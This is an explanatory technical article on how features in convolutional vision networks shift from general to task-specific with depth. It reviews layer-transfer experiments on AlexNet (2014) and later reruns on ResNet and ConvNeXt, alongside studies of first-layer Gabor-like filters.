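# From general to specific features with depth in vision networks: what layer transfer and model comparison show

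## What general and specific features are, and two ways to test a layer

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as tabby cat, traffic light and volcano. For most of the 2010s, the usual design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer processes the output of the one below. The network learns what each layer computes through training. Researchers have long wanted to know whether the early layers learn features that almost any vision task could use while the late layers learn features specific to the network's own labels, and if so, where in the stack the change happens.

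### From pixels to activations

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes what a unit does in two steps. First, the unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. If three units below it have outputs f(z₁), f(z₂) and f(z₃), the total is x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃). Then a simple fixed function f turns x into the unit's output, f(x), which is called its activation. In AlexNet, the paper's network, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes the weights, which start out random. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training images.

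Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the units at every position share one set of weights, called a filter. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 3 deep (for red, green and blue), for a total of 363 weights per filter. Sliding one filter across the image gives a grid of activations called a channel. The activations are high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in later ordinary convolutional layers cover small patches of the channels below in the same way.

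A layer's depth is the number of layers between it and the image, so a deep layer is far from the image and close to the network's output. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, while ResNet-50, a later design, has 49 convolutional layers before its classifier.

To study a layer, researchers run a set of images through the network and record the layer's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. This table is the layer's representation.

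### What the first and last layers contain

The question of where features change from general to specific took its present form in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues. The paper starts from a surprising regularity. Nearly all networks trained on natural images learn edge detectors that resemble Gabor filters, and blobs of colour, in their first layer. These filters appeared whether or not the networks were trained with labels, and so consistently that their absence made people suspect badly chosen training settings or a bug.

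A Gabor filter is a wave under a soft round window, or, as *GaborNet* (2019) defines it, a sinusoid modulated by a Gaussian. Its real-valued form is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ),

where x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation. The angle of rotation sets the direction of the stripes, ω their spacing, ψ where light and dark fall, and σ how far the pattern reaches. Such a filter gives a high activation where the patch contains an edge or stripe at its own angle. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) shows examples from LeNet, VGG and ResNet, three convolutional designs of different ages, and notes their likeness to V1, the first stage of visual processing in the animal cortex. By 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (2020), could call the observation widely accepted, and Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The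 Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, who dispute a good deal of what people have since concluded about deeper layers, take it as given.

One exception is in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), where an AlexNet trained without labels on raw colour images learned first-layer filters that mostly captured colour alone. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers first ran the images through a Sobel filter, a standard edge-enhancing step.

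Looking at pictures of filters is a weak way to establish that they are the same, and Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, replaced it with a measurement. They cut the training images into patches the size of a filter and computed the patches' principal components, a set of basic patterns that runs from smooth colour to fine, fast-changing texture. For a 3 × 3 filter over three colours there are 27 such patterns. For each pattern uᵢ they averaged the squared response of the layer's K filters wₖ:

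eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

The 27 resulting numbers are the layer's energy profile, and the correlation between two profiles measures how alike two first layers are. For VGG11, an eleven-layer network, the correlation between networks trained from different random starting weights was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Between VGG11 and a ResNet it was lower, from 0.80 to 0.92. Between a trained first layer and its own random starting point it was close to zero. The measure ignores the order of the filters and any rotation of the whole set, so a high correlation shows that two layers are sensitive to the same range of patterns, but not that each filter in one has a match in the other.

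The obvious explanation is that edges help a network to recognise objects. It does not survive the next experiment. Chowers and Weiss trained the same networks on random labels, where there is nothing to recognise, and got almost the same profile: its correlation with the profile from true labels was 0.90 to 0.96. They trace the sameness to the images and to gradient descent. For a very simple linear network they prove that, apart from a small term left over from the starting weights,

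eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ,

where λᵢ measures how much the training patches vary along pattern i, η is the step size of gradient descent and t the number of steps. The labels do not enter. Where the images vary strongly, the numerator soon comes close to 1 and eᵢ falls off as 1/λᵢ. Where they vary faintly, training has hardly begun and eᵢ still grows with λᵢ. The layer is left most sensitive to patterns of middling fineness, and that is where the profiles of real networks peak as well. The formula correlates at about 0.9 or better with those real profiles, including those of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

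The proof assumes that labels are unrelated to any single patch pattern. Chowers and Weiss checked this assumption and found it roughly true of real datasets. They also built a version of CIFAR-10 that violated it by sorting the images into ten classes according to their energy along one pattern. On that version, the profiles from true and random labels no longer resembled each other.

The last layer is specific to its task. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes ends in 1,000 units, one per class, and the unit for "acorn" is no help in a task without acorns. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that features must change from general to specific somewhere between the first layer and the last. They asked how to measure this transition, whether it happens suddenly at one layer or gradually over several, and whether it happens near the bottom, middle or top of the network.

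### Reuse and agreement

People tend to confuse two questions. One is whether a layer learned on task A can be used for task B, and the other is whether separately trained networks learn the same layer.

Yosinski and colleagues define generality in terms of reuse: features learned on task A are general to the extent that they work for task B. A general feature works as well on the new task as features learned on that task would, while a specific feature works well only for the task or dataset it came from. Generality therefore depends on the pair of tasks, and a layer that transfers from cats to dogs may well fail on chest X-rays.

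In a transfer test, the experimenter trains a network on task A, copies its first n layers into a new network, gives the layers above them random weights, and trains the new network on task B. If it does as well as a network trained on B from the start, the copied layers are general with respect to B. The experimenter can freeze the copied layers, holding their weights fixed while the rest train, or fine-tune them, letting training on B change their weights too. In practical work the choice depends mostly on data. With few images and many weights, fine-tuning risks overfitting (fitting the training images so closely that accuracy on new ones suffers), so engineers often freeze. Freezing is also the stricter test of a layer, since fine-tuning can repair one that did not fit. Because splitting a network may itself hurt performance, Yosinski and colleagues added a selffer control, in which the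 copied layers come from a network trained on the same task as the new network.

To test agreement, researchers train several networks separately and compare their representations of the same images, without moving any layers. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) study this as convergent learning, the degree to which independently trained systems arrive at similar internal representations. The networks may differ in design, in training data, or only in the random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Networks that differ only in seed are instances of the same network.

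Scoring agreement is awkward because the columns of two tables do not line up. Unit 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 12 in the other, and it may not correspond to any single unit. Suppose that two units in one network, before f acts on them, give (1, 0) for a photograph of a cat and (0, 1) for a photograph of a car. In another network, the same photographs give (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No column of the second table matches a column of the first, but the second table is the first rotated by 45 degrees. The two photographs are as far apart as before, and the weights of the next layer could undo the rotation. Chowers and Weiss give this as a reason why comparing neurons one at a time can mislead. The formula that scores how alike two tables are is called a similarity index, and whether the two networks agree depends on which differences it ignores.

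Li and colleagues found in 2015 that separately trained networks have both some features that match individually and some that match only as shared subspaces, which are sets of directions that each network spreads over its units in its own way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that in later and larger comparisons, early layers still match early layers and late layers still match late layers, even under strict matching.

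A layer can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two networks learn the same 500 classes from different seeds. Unit 7 of the last layer represents the same class in both, so on every image that both classify correctly, the same unit has the highest activation in both. The labels force this agreement. But the layer can't be reused for classes it was never trained on, so Yosinski and colleagues left it out of their transfer tests.

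The reverse also happens. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained everything above it on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks performance hardly changed, because the later layers compensated, even though the random layer's energy profile looked nothing like a trained one's. It is doubtful how far this result extends. In 2014 Yosinski and colleagues tried random filters in an eight-layer network on the much larger ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more, though they allowed that other settings might have done much better. Still, the CIFAR-10 result is enough to show that a layer can work well without being the one that networks learn.

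Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what the parts of a trained network compute. Agreement between networks matters for this work because explaining a feature in one network is more useful if the feature recurs in others. Olah and colleagues suggest that if features recur, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", and that if they mostly do not, the field would have to concentrate on a handful of important models.

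### Three things called a feature

Experiments on deep layers sometimes reach opposite conclusions partly because "feature" means different things in them.

It can mean the weights of a spatial filter, the small grid of numbers itself. Babaiee and colleagues test features in this sense. Their main subject is a family of networks that split each convolution in two. A depthwise step applies one spatial filter K to each channel X separately, and a pointwise step, a 1 × 1 convolution, mixes the channels with a second set of weights W:

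Y_c = X_c ∗ K_c for each channel c, and then Z = Σ_c Y_c W_c.

They copy and freeze the spatial filters K, and train the mixing weights W from scratch. In a follow-up from the same group, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) claim that the thousands of spatial filters in such networks are mostly scaled and shifted copies of eight patterns.

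A feature can also be a column of the representation table or, by extension, the whole table, which holds a layer's activations on a particular set of images. Similarity indices work on these activations. Olah and colleagues point out a weakness in this definition. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could have highly correlated activations, since dogs have fur, and still be different features.

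When they call features different, they are referring to the whole computation from the pixels to the activation, with all the layers along the way treated as one function. Their glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that assigns one number to each image. When Yosinski and colleagues copy layers 1 to n and freeze them, they carry over this entire function. Interpretability work on newer models has added other senses of the word, including directions in activation space and components of circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

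The distinction between a filter's weights and the function it computes hardly matters in the first layer, where the filter acts directly on the pixels and its weights fix the function. It matters a great deal in deeper layers, where the function also depends on what the input channel responds to. For example, a depthwise filter in a deep layer might respond to a bright spot on a darker ground. With the same weights, it computes one function of the image on a channel that is active for fur and a very different one on a channel that is active for wheel rims. A finding that deep spatial filters transfer between tasks is therefore compatible with a finding that deep layers, copied whole, are tied to their task.

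Two layers can also have similar activations but compute different functions, because the table of activations covers only the images chosen for it. For example, two networks trained on photographs may give nearly matching tables for photographs but very different ones for pencil sketches, which are out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind the networks were not trained on. Comparing the tables again on such images is one way to test whether the two functions are similar more generally or only on familiar kinds of images.

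## Copying frozen layers between two halves of ImageNet: AlexNet, 2014

By 2013 engineers knew that they could reuse most of an ImageNet network for other tasks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept a trained network fixed, added a new softmax classifier on top (a final layer that turns scores into class probabilities) and trained only that layer on other datasets. That same year, Donahue and colleagues did something similar with DeCAF, a set of features taken from the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. These successes suggested that even quite deep layers were fairly general.

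Yosinski and colleagues argue that earlier reports had only noticed that transfer did much better than training on the target task alone. That comparison leaves open how good the borrowed features are, because a large network trained from scratch on a small dataset overfits. Borrowed features can easily beat it and still be much worse than features learned from plenty of images of the right kind. For a harder test, they used a target task with about 645,000 training images, enough for a network trained only on that task to do well, and the copied layers had to match that network's performance.

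### Two tasks from one dataset

To get two tasks, they randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B. This is an easy case for transfer because a random split makes the sets similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, from tabby to cheetah, so each half gets six or seven on average. A network trained on A will have learned to tell some cats apart in ways that should help with the cats in B.

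The network was the version of AlexNet that came with Caffe, a software library. Its first five layers are convolutional. Layers 6, 7 and 8 are fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Training one network took nine and a half days on a graphics card. It ran for 450,000 steps of gradient descent with 256 images each, or about 180 passes through half of ImageNet.

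A network trained on B from the start, which the paper calls baseB, ranked the correct class first for 62.5% of the validation images (images held back from training). The same design trained on all 1,000 classes reached 57.5%. Having half as many classes to choose from raised accuracy by more than the expected loss from having half as many training images.

### Four kinds of network

The main experiment is the transfer test with n frozen layers, for every n from 1 to 7. With n = 3, the new network has layers 1 to 3 from the network trained on A, and only layers 4 to 8 learn on B. Yosinski and colleagues call this network A3B, and the general case AnB.

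A3B could score worse than baseB for two reasons. Its first three layers were trained on A and may be specific to that task. Its upper layers also had to learn on top of frozen layers instead of training together with them, which could lower accuracy by itself. Comparing A3B with baseB doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The selffer control, B3B, has its first three layers copied from baseB and frozen, with new upper layers trained on B. All of its features were learned on the task used to test it, so any loss in accuracy comes from splitting the network between layers 3 and 4, not from a change of task.

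Both networks also have a fine-tuned version, A3B+ and B3B+, in which the copied layers keep learning along with the new ones. B3B+ tests whether the damage from the cut disappears once all the layers can adjust to each other again. It also controls for training time, because a network with copied and fine-tuned layers has been trained twice.

The series stops at n = 7 because the last layer is specific to the classes it was trained on. Yosinski and colleagues made four random splits and copied layers both from A to B and from B to A. They pooled the two directions because the classes are assigned to the halves at random, so the labels A and B are interchangeable. For one split in one direction, training one network of each kind at each n means 28 networks, or about 266 days on a single graphics card, which helps explain why they had few runs per layer.

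### What the cut alone costs

B1B and B2B matched baseB, so the layers above the first one or two can be reinitialized and retrained on the same task without losing accuracy. The selffer networks cut at layers 3 to 6 did worse than baseB, especially those cut at layers 4 and 5. The drop was small at layer 6, and at layer 7 accuracy was again close to the base level.

The dip in accuracy at the middle layers is odd because B4B could have matched baseB. Its frozen layers 1 to 4 are baseB's own, so with baseB's original layers 5 to 8 above them it would have been the same network and scored 62.5%. Gradient descent found those upper layers when it trained all eight layers together, but it did not find upper layers as good when it started from random weights above the frozen base.

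Yosinski and colleagues call the cause fragile co-adaptation. During joint training, units in neighbouring layers come to depend on each other. For example, a unit in layer 5 may rely on a particular mixture of outputs from layer 4, while layer 4 keeps adjusting to how layer 5 uses them. Once layer 4 is frozen, layer 5 has to relearn the same arrangement by itself, which layers in the middle of AlexNet apparently could not do.

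The difficulty goes away near the top of the network, and the paper gives two possible reasons. There may be less to relearn, since B7B has to learn only layer 8, which amounts to a linear classifier on fixed inputs, and gradient descent handles those well. Or layers 6 and 7, and layers 7 and 8, may depend on each other less than lower layers do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. As far as Yosinski and colleagues knew, nobody had previously reported that this kind of difficulty could be worse in the middle of a network than at either end.

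### Splitting the loss in two

With the control in hand, the total loss at any layer n splits into two parts:

baseB − AnB = (baseB − BnB) + (BnB − AnB).

The left side is the accuracy lost by using A's first n layers. On the right, baseB − BnB is the loss from cutting the network, which is due to co-adaptation. BnB − AnB is the further loss from using features from A instead of B, which is due to specificity.

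At layer 7, A7B scored about 8 points below baseB, at roughly 54.5%, while B7B had nearly recovered to baseB's 62.5%. So almost all of the 8-point drop comes from specificity and almost none from co-adaptation.

The paper gives accuracies for the middle layers only as points on a graph, but its text is enough to set limits on the losses. The loss from copying A's layers grows with depth and reaches 8 points at layer 7, so at layer 5 it can hardly be more than 8. Yosinski and colleagues report that co-adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5, so specificity must account for less than half of the loss at layer 5, or under 4 points. For example, if A5B were 5 points below baseB, at 57.5%, then B5B would have to be below 60%, and the features copied from A would account for less than 2.5 points of the loss. The loss from specificity therefore at least doubles between layers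 5 and 7, while the loss from co-adaptation almost disappears.

| Copied and frozen layers | Layers from the same task (BnB) | Layers from the other task (AnB) | Larger part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | no loss | almost no loss | neither |
| 1 to 3 | some loss | slight loss | co-adaptation |
| 1 to 4, 1 to 5 | largest loss | clear loss | co-adaptation |
| 1 to 6 | nearly at base level | clear loss | specificity |
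| 1 to 7 | nearly at base level | about 8 points | specificity |

For two random halves of ImageNet, Yosinski and colleagues found no single layer at which features stop being general. Second-layer features were almost completely general, a new finding in 2014 because researchers had mostly studied the first layer. Features then became gradually less general, with most of the change in the top layers.

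Some later accounts of the result do not separate the two parts of the accuracy loss. *On the Impact of Data Set Size in Transfer Learning* (Soekhoe, 2016) summarizes the result as showing that the first three layers hold generic, reusable features and that later layers grow steadily more specific to the source data. This does little harm as a rule of thumb for engineers, because freezing layer 4 lowers accuracy whatever the reason. But it places the change from general to specific features too early in the network, since much of the loss at layers 4 and 5 also appears when the copied layers come from the same task.

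The subtraction assumes, however, that the cut itself lowers accuracy as much when the layers below it come from A as when they come from B. A good set of upper layers certainly exists for B4B, since baseB has one, but nobody knows how well the best possible upper layers would do for A4B. Gradient descent might fall further short of that best in A4B than in B4B, in which case the formula counts some training failure as specificity, or it might fall less short. The uncertainty is greatest at the middle layers, where training the upper layers is hard, and small at layer 7, where only a linear classifier remains to be learned. The claim that layer 7 is partly specific to its task is therefore much firmer than any exact split between specificity and training failure at layers 4 and 5.

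### When the copied layers go on learning

With fine-tuning, the selffer networks (BnB+) performed close to baseB at every n. This fits the idea that the frozen versions lost accuracy at middle values of n because one of two co-adapted layers was frozen while the other was retrained.

The fine-tuned transfer networks, AnB+, beat baseB by an average of 1.6% over the seven values of n, which Yosinski and colleagues had not expected. The second round of training cannot fully explain this gain, because BnB+ was also trained for 900,000 steps in all and AnB+ still beat it by 1.4%. With at least five layers copied, the gain was 2.1% over baseB and 1.7% over BnB+. Copying more layers helped a little, although even a single copied layer gave some gain.

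Until then, people usually copied layers because the new task had too few images. Here copying helped even though the new task had plenty. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the effect of the first dataset persists through 450,000 further training steps, even though the top layers started from random values. An AnB+ network has trained on both halves, about 1.29 million images, while baseB and BnB+ trained on only one. They had too few runs to trust the result for any single layer, so they averaged over several layers. They were somewhat reassured that the results for layers 5, 6 and 7 were almost identical, although each came from different random starting weights.

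Fine-tuned networks, though common in practice, provide almost no evidence about whether features are general. A7B and A7B+ start with the same seven layers copied from A. A7B, which keeps them frozen, is 8 points worse than baseB, while A7B+, which fine-tunes them on B, is slightly better than baseB. An experimenter with only the fine-tuned result could easily conclude that all seven layers were general, when training had changed them to suit B.

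### Man-made things and natural things

A random split of ImageNet puts cats and dogs in both halves. To find two tasks as different as the dataset allows, Yosinski and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 classes fall under each heading in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. "Entity" covers all of them and "physical entity" covers 997. Further down, "artifact" covers 522 and "organism" covers 410, with no overlap between the two.

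That left 68 classes in neither group, which they assigned by hand after looking at sample pictures. Pizza, bagel and cup went with the man-made things, and strawberry, banana and volcano with the natural ones. The final split had 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones. A conference reviewer said this part of the work relied on manual decisions. Yosinski and colleagues answered that ImageNet had no other pair of large groups without overlap, and that they had used their own judgement only for those 68 classes, on questions such as whether a cooked squash is natural.

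With this split, the accuracy lost by freezing layers grew faster with depth. At layer 7 the loss averaged 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. The lowest layers still transferred well. In 2019, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which studied the same questions with later networks, described the 2014 result as showing that the first layer could be frozen without harm but the layers above it could not.

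The 25-point loss at layer 7 is the most quoted result in the paper, but the evidence behind it is thinner than for the random halves. For the man-made/natural split, the paper shows base and transfer networks but no selffer networks, so it doesn't separate the loss caused by cutting the network from the loss caused by unsuitable features. This matters little at layer 7. Cutting there barely reduced accuracy on the random split, and there is little reason to expect a much larger effect here, so most of the 25 points are probably due to features that do not suit the new task. At layers 4 and 5, the share of the loss that comes from the cut is unknown. Yet Babaiee and colleagues, describing how the field received the experiment, trace the accepted view that filters specialise more with depth to these steepening losses between dissimilar tasks.

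Networks trained for the natural classes scored higher than those trained for the man-made ones, whether or not they had copied layers. Yosinski and colleagues could not say whether this was because there were about a hundred fewer natural classes or because animals and plants are easier to tell apart. The 25-point figure is an average over both directions, so neither half alone accounts for it.

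### Copied layers against random ones

The comparison with random filters was meant to provide a baseline for judging whether layers copied from so distant a task were useful despite the 25-point loss. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues had found that random convolutional filters, followed by a few fixed steps such as pooling (which keeps only a summary of each small neighbourhood of activations), worked almost as well as trained ones. If that were also true of AlexNet, high accuracy with copied layers would be poor evidence that those layers had transferred anything useful.

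Jarrett and colleagues' 2009 finding that random filters can work almost as well as trained ones did not hold for AlexNet on ImageNet, where accuracy fell quickly when layers were random. They had used much smaller networks, with two or three learned layers, and Caltech-101, a small dataset on which trained filters may overfit. Yosinski and colleagues suspected that the random filters had looked good in 2009 because the trained ones were poor. In AlexNet, layers copied from the opposite half of the man-made/natural split did better than random ones, so they carried some useful information.

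They trained their network on smaller and smaller portions of ImageNet to find out whether it overfitted. The normal schedule was too slow for this, so they used one with a higher learning rate and fewer than half the steps. The network reached 47.6% accuracy with 500 images per class, 54.1% with 1,000, and 55.2% with the full 1,300. They took the flattening as a sign that overfitting was slight and that much more data would hardly help. That may be a little too confident, because the last step added only 30% more images, while the doubling from 500 to 1,000 had raised accuracy by 6.5 points.

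The same runs cast doubt on the random-filter result. With 100 images per class, the ordinary network, with all its layers free to learn, also ended at 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. It did no better with 50, 25, 10 or 5 images per class. Training had failed to get started, so these scores don't measure how useful AlexNet's features are. The paper gives the same explanation for the network with three random layers, whose error on the training images never came down. The results support the conclusion that copied layers beat random ones under these settings, and that even one or two random layers hurt performance. The near-chance scores from layer 3 on reflect a fragile training recipe more than the value of random filters.

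### How far the numbers reach

The figures rest on few runs. Four random splits gave eight base networks, which is a decent number for the 62.5%, but each later point came from only a handful of networks. For the man-made/natural split, the paper describes one base network per half. Yosinski and colleagues were still running more trials when they answered the referees. The large effects are not in doubt, because the difference between a gap of 25 points and one of 8 is too big to come from the choice of random seed. The finer claims are less certain, such as a slight loss at layer 3, or a gain of 1.6% that became visible only after averaging over seven layers.

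Generality depends on the pair of tasks, so neither the 8-point nor the 25-point drop in accuracy is the true figure for layer 7. Two pairs are enough to show that the distance between tasks matters but too few to show how the drop depends on it, and the method takes too much compute to test the distances in between.

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, ran into this problem when they wanted a whole family of tasks. Each of their networks takes the coordinates of a point on a square, rather than an image, and returns the electric potential there from a small charge at position x′. Varying x′ gives any number of tasks, with a known distance between any two. They measured a layer's generality by how similar it was across networks trained on different positions, reasoning that if one representation works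 well for many tasks, networks trained on any of those tasks should learn it. They then checked a subset of cases with the 2014 protocol of copying and freezing, and the two methods agreed closely. For most network sizes, the first layer was the most general and each deeper layer was more specific than the last, although this order partly broke down in very wide networks.

A similar gradient from general to specific features appears in such different networks that it is less likely to be a quirk of AlexNet. Inferring that layers are similar because they can be reused is less safe in general than it was in this case. Chowers and Weiss found that random first layers worked well on CIFAR-10 without resembling the layers that networks learn.

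*What is being transferred in transfer learning* (2020) examined how far a layer's trained weights can be moved without much harm to the network's performance. This region, called a valley, is narrower for higher layers. The paper takes this as confirmation that features specialise with depth and that networks reuse mainly the layers close to the input. However, a narrow valley directly shows only that a layer tolerates little change, so it supports the 2014 result indirectly.

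Even when one half contains man-made objects and the other natural ones, both come from a single collection assembled in one way, and Yosinski and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels. A layer that transfers between the halves therefore does not depend on the list of classes, but it could still depend on the kind of picture. Soekhoe raised this in 2016, along with the fact that the target set was always large. He repeated the copying with reduced versions of ImageNet and Places2, a collection from a different domain, while shrinking the target set step by step. With few target images, freezing the initial layers gave better results. This result is more about overfitting than generality, because freezing a layer can help simply by preventing its weights from being fitted to a small sample. The losses measured in 2014, with 645,000 target images, therefore don't predict how freezing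 would affect performance with only a few thousand.

The last limit is that depth and layer type change together in AlexNet. Specificity takes over at layers 6 and 7, which are also the first fully connected layers. An experiment on this one design cannot separate the effect of depth from that of full connection, and a network that stays convolutional almost to the end might behave differently. How well the network was trained might also matter. When Babaiee and colleagues reran the man-made/natural split in 2025, a ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers copied, and a ConvNeXt with copied spatial filters lost no accuracy.

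## The same split on ResNets and ConvNeXt, 2025

In a 2025 paper subtitled "Deep Filters Are General", Babaiee and colleagues reran the man-made/natural split on newer networks and reached a conclusion opposed to the usual reading of the 2014 result. They propose that certain sets of filters, which they call master key filters, are general for visual data, and that the spatial filters of a common family of networks tend towards these sets during training, whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

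Most of the argument rests on two experiments. Babaiee and colleagues froze only the spatial filters in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, but froze whole layers in ResNets, as Yosinski and colleagues had done with AlexNet in 2014. The numerical results for ConvNeXt were more striking, but the ResNet experiment repeats the 2014 test more closely.

### Depthwise and pointwise convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions and different channels with one set of weights. With C input and C output channels, it has a separate k × k filter for every input-output pair, or k²C² weights. A depthwise-separable layer splits the convolution into a depthwise step with k²C weights and a pointwise step with C². For 7 × 7 filters and 96 channels, the ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and the separable one 13,920.

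Suppose one channel is active for fur and another for small dark discs. The depthwise step can blur either channel, shift it slightly or pick out its edges, but only the pointwise step can combine the two. For example, it can add the blurred fur channel to the disc channel to get a channel that is active for an animal's eye.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, describe how ConvNeXt stacks these steps. A block starts with a depthwise convolution, usually 7 × 7, which is the only step that filters across positions. After normalisation, a pointwise convolution increases the number of channels, a nonlinear function follows, and a second pointwise convolution reduces the number again. A residual connection then adds the block's input to its output.

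The depthwise filters also hold few of the weights. ConvNeXt-Tiny has 18 blocks and 6,624 depthwise filters of 49 weights each, about 325,000 weights in all. Its pointwise steps, which widen the channels fourfold, hold about 25.9 million. Freezing every depthwise filter therefore fixes little more than 1% of the weights in the blocks.

### Man-made filters in a network for natural things

Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made classes and copied the depthwise filters of its first n blocks into a new network. They froze the copied filters, randomly initialized all other weights, and trained the new network on the natural classes. Accuracy showed no substantial trend as n increased. With all 18 layers of filters copied, the network scored 86.9%, the same as the baseline network trained normally on the natural classes.

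They then made the test harsher. In one version they shuffled the copied filters at random across layers, so that a filter from the last block could end up in the first. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 86.2%. In another they kept only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network, so that 288 filters replaced 6,624 and each was used 23 times on average. Accuracy was again 86.9%. The paper reports one figure per condition and no spread over random seeds, so the 0.7 points lost by shuffling may be noise.

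This is strong evidence about filter shapes. A network for animals and plants does not need spatial filters learned on animals and plants, and its deep layers don't need spatial filters learned in deep layers. The paper also claims that the result contradicts the 2014 finding, which is doubtful. The layers frozen in 2014 included the weights that combine channels, whereas the new ConvNeXt network could relearn all of those weights. If features for natural things differ from features for man-made things mainly in how they combine simpler features, ConvNeXt could have learned entirely new deep features on top of the frozen filters without losing any accuracy.

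In the version with three layers' filters, the network built good deep features using spatial filters from the first three blocks, which can't contain anything specific to later blocks. The difference between deep and shallow features must therefore come from the other weights or from the activations that the filters receive.

### Transfers among six datasets

The two halves of ImageNet come from one collection, so Babaiee and colleagues also moved filters between datasets that look different: Food 101 (photographs of dishes), Sketch (hand drawings), CIFAR-10, STL-10 (animals and objects), Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Oxford Flowers. They used a smaller network, ConvNeXt-Femto. For each target dataset, they took networks trained on each of the other five datasets and on ImageNet, copied and froze all the depthwise filters, and trained the rest of the network for 300 epochs (passes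 through the training images).

This time they included a selffer control, with filters copied from a network trained on the target dataset. They also ran the opposite experiment, copying and freezing the pointwise layers and training everything else. The table shows the results of both as per cent accuracy on the target dataset.

| Target (training images) | Trained normally | Own depthwise filters, frozen | Best depthwise filters from elsewhere | Worst depthwise filters from elsewhere | Own pointwise layers, frozen |
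|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (75,000) | 87.6 | 87.3 | 87.6 (ImageNet) | 78.2 (Pets) | 63.6 |
| Sketch (50,000) | 66.6 | 66.6 | 67.1 (ImageNet) | 61.0 (Flowers) | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 96.9 | 97.1 | 97.2 (Sketch) | 95.8 (Flowers) | 87.7 |
| STL-10 (5,000) | 80.4 | 82.7 | 85.2 (CIFAR-10) | 79.3 (Pets, Flowers) | 70.5 |
| Pets (4,000) | 36.3 | 52.4 | 63.9 (Sketch) | 45.2 (Flowers) | 43.6 |
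| Flowers (2,000) | 66.0 | 69.1 | 73.3 (CIFAR-10) | 69.0 (Pets) | 57.0 |

The number of images seems to matter much more than their kind. Filters from Pets and Flowers, the two smallest sets, did worst nearly everywhere. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that filters from larger datasets consistently beat filters from smaller ones, regardless of how similar the domains are. That holds as a tendency, but Pets is a strong exception. On its cat and dog photographs, ImageNet filters reached 56.0%, less than filters from Food, Sketch (hand drawings), STL-10 or CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet is by far the largest source and contains plenty of cats and dogs.

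The paper also reports that no two datasets harmed each other, although mutual harm would be expected if filters were tied to their domain. This holds only if losses of 0.1 points are treated as zero, which is reasonable. Food and CIFAR-10 filters each lowered accuracy on the other dataset, as did Pets and Flowers filters, but one of the two losses in each pair was only 0.1 points.

However, a loss of 9 points on Food with filters from Pets is not small, and by the definition of a general feature, it means that the Pets filters are not general for Food. The proposed explanation, that a few thousand images are too few to train good filters, fits the pattern by dataset size. It also means that ConvNeXt-Femto can't perform well with just any filters.

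The gains on the small targets are less informative about transfer between tasks than they look. On Pets, a network trained normally reached only 36.3%, while the same network with its own filters copied back and frozen reached 52.4%. Since nothing was transferred between tasks, most of that difference must come from starting with trained filters or from having fewer weights to fit to 3,680 images. Soekhoe's 2016 finding that freezing early layers helps when there are few target images is consistent with this explanation.

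The same caution applies to a layer-by-layer version of the Food-to-Pets transfer. As Babaiee and colleagues copied more layers of filters, accuracy on Pets rose, then levelled off after about eight of the twelve. They contrast this with the falling curves of 2014. But AlexNet had about 645,000 target images in its random-split test. With only a few thousand target images, one would expect accuracy to rise because frozen weights prevent overfitting, whether or not the filters are general.

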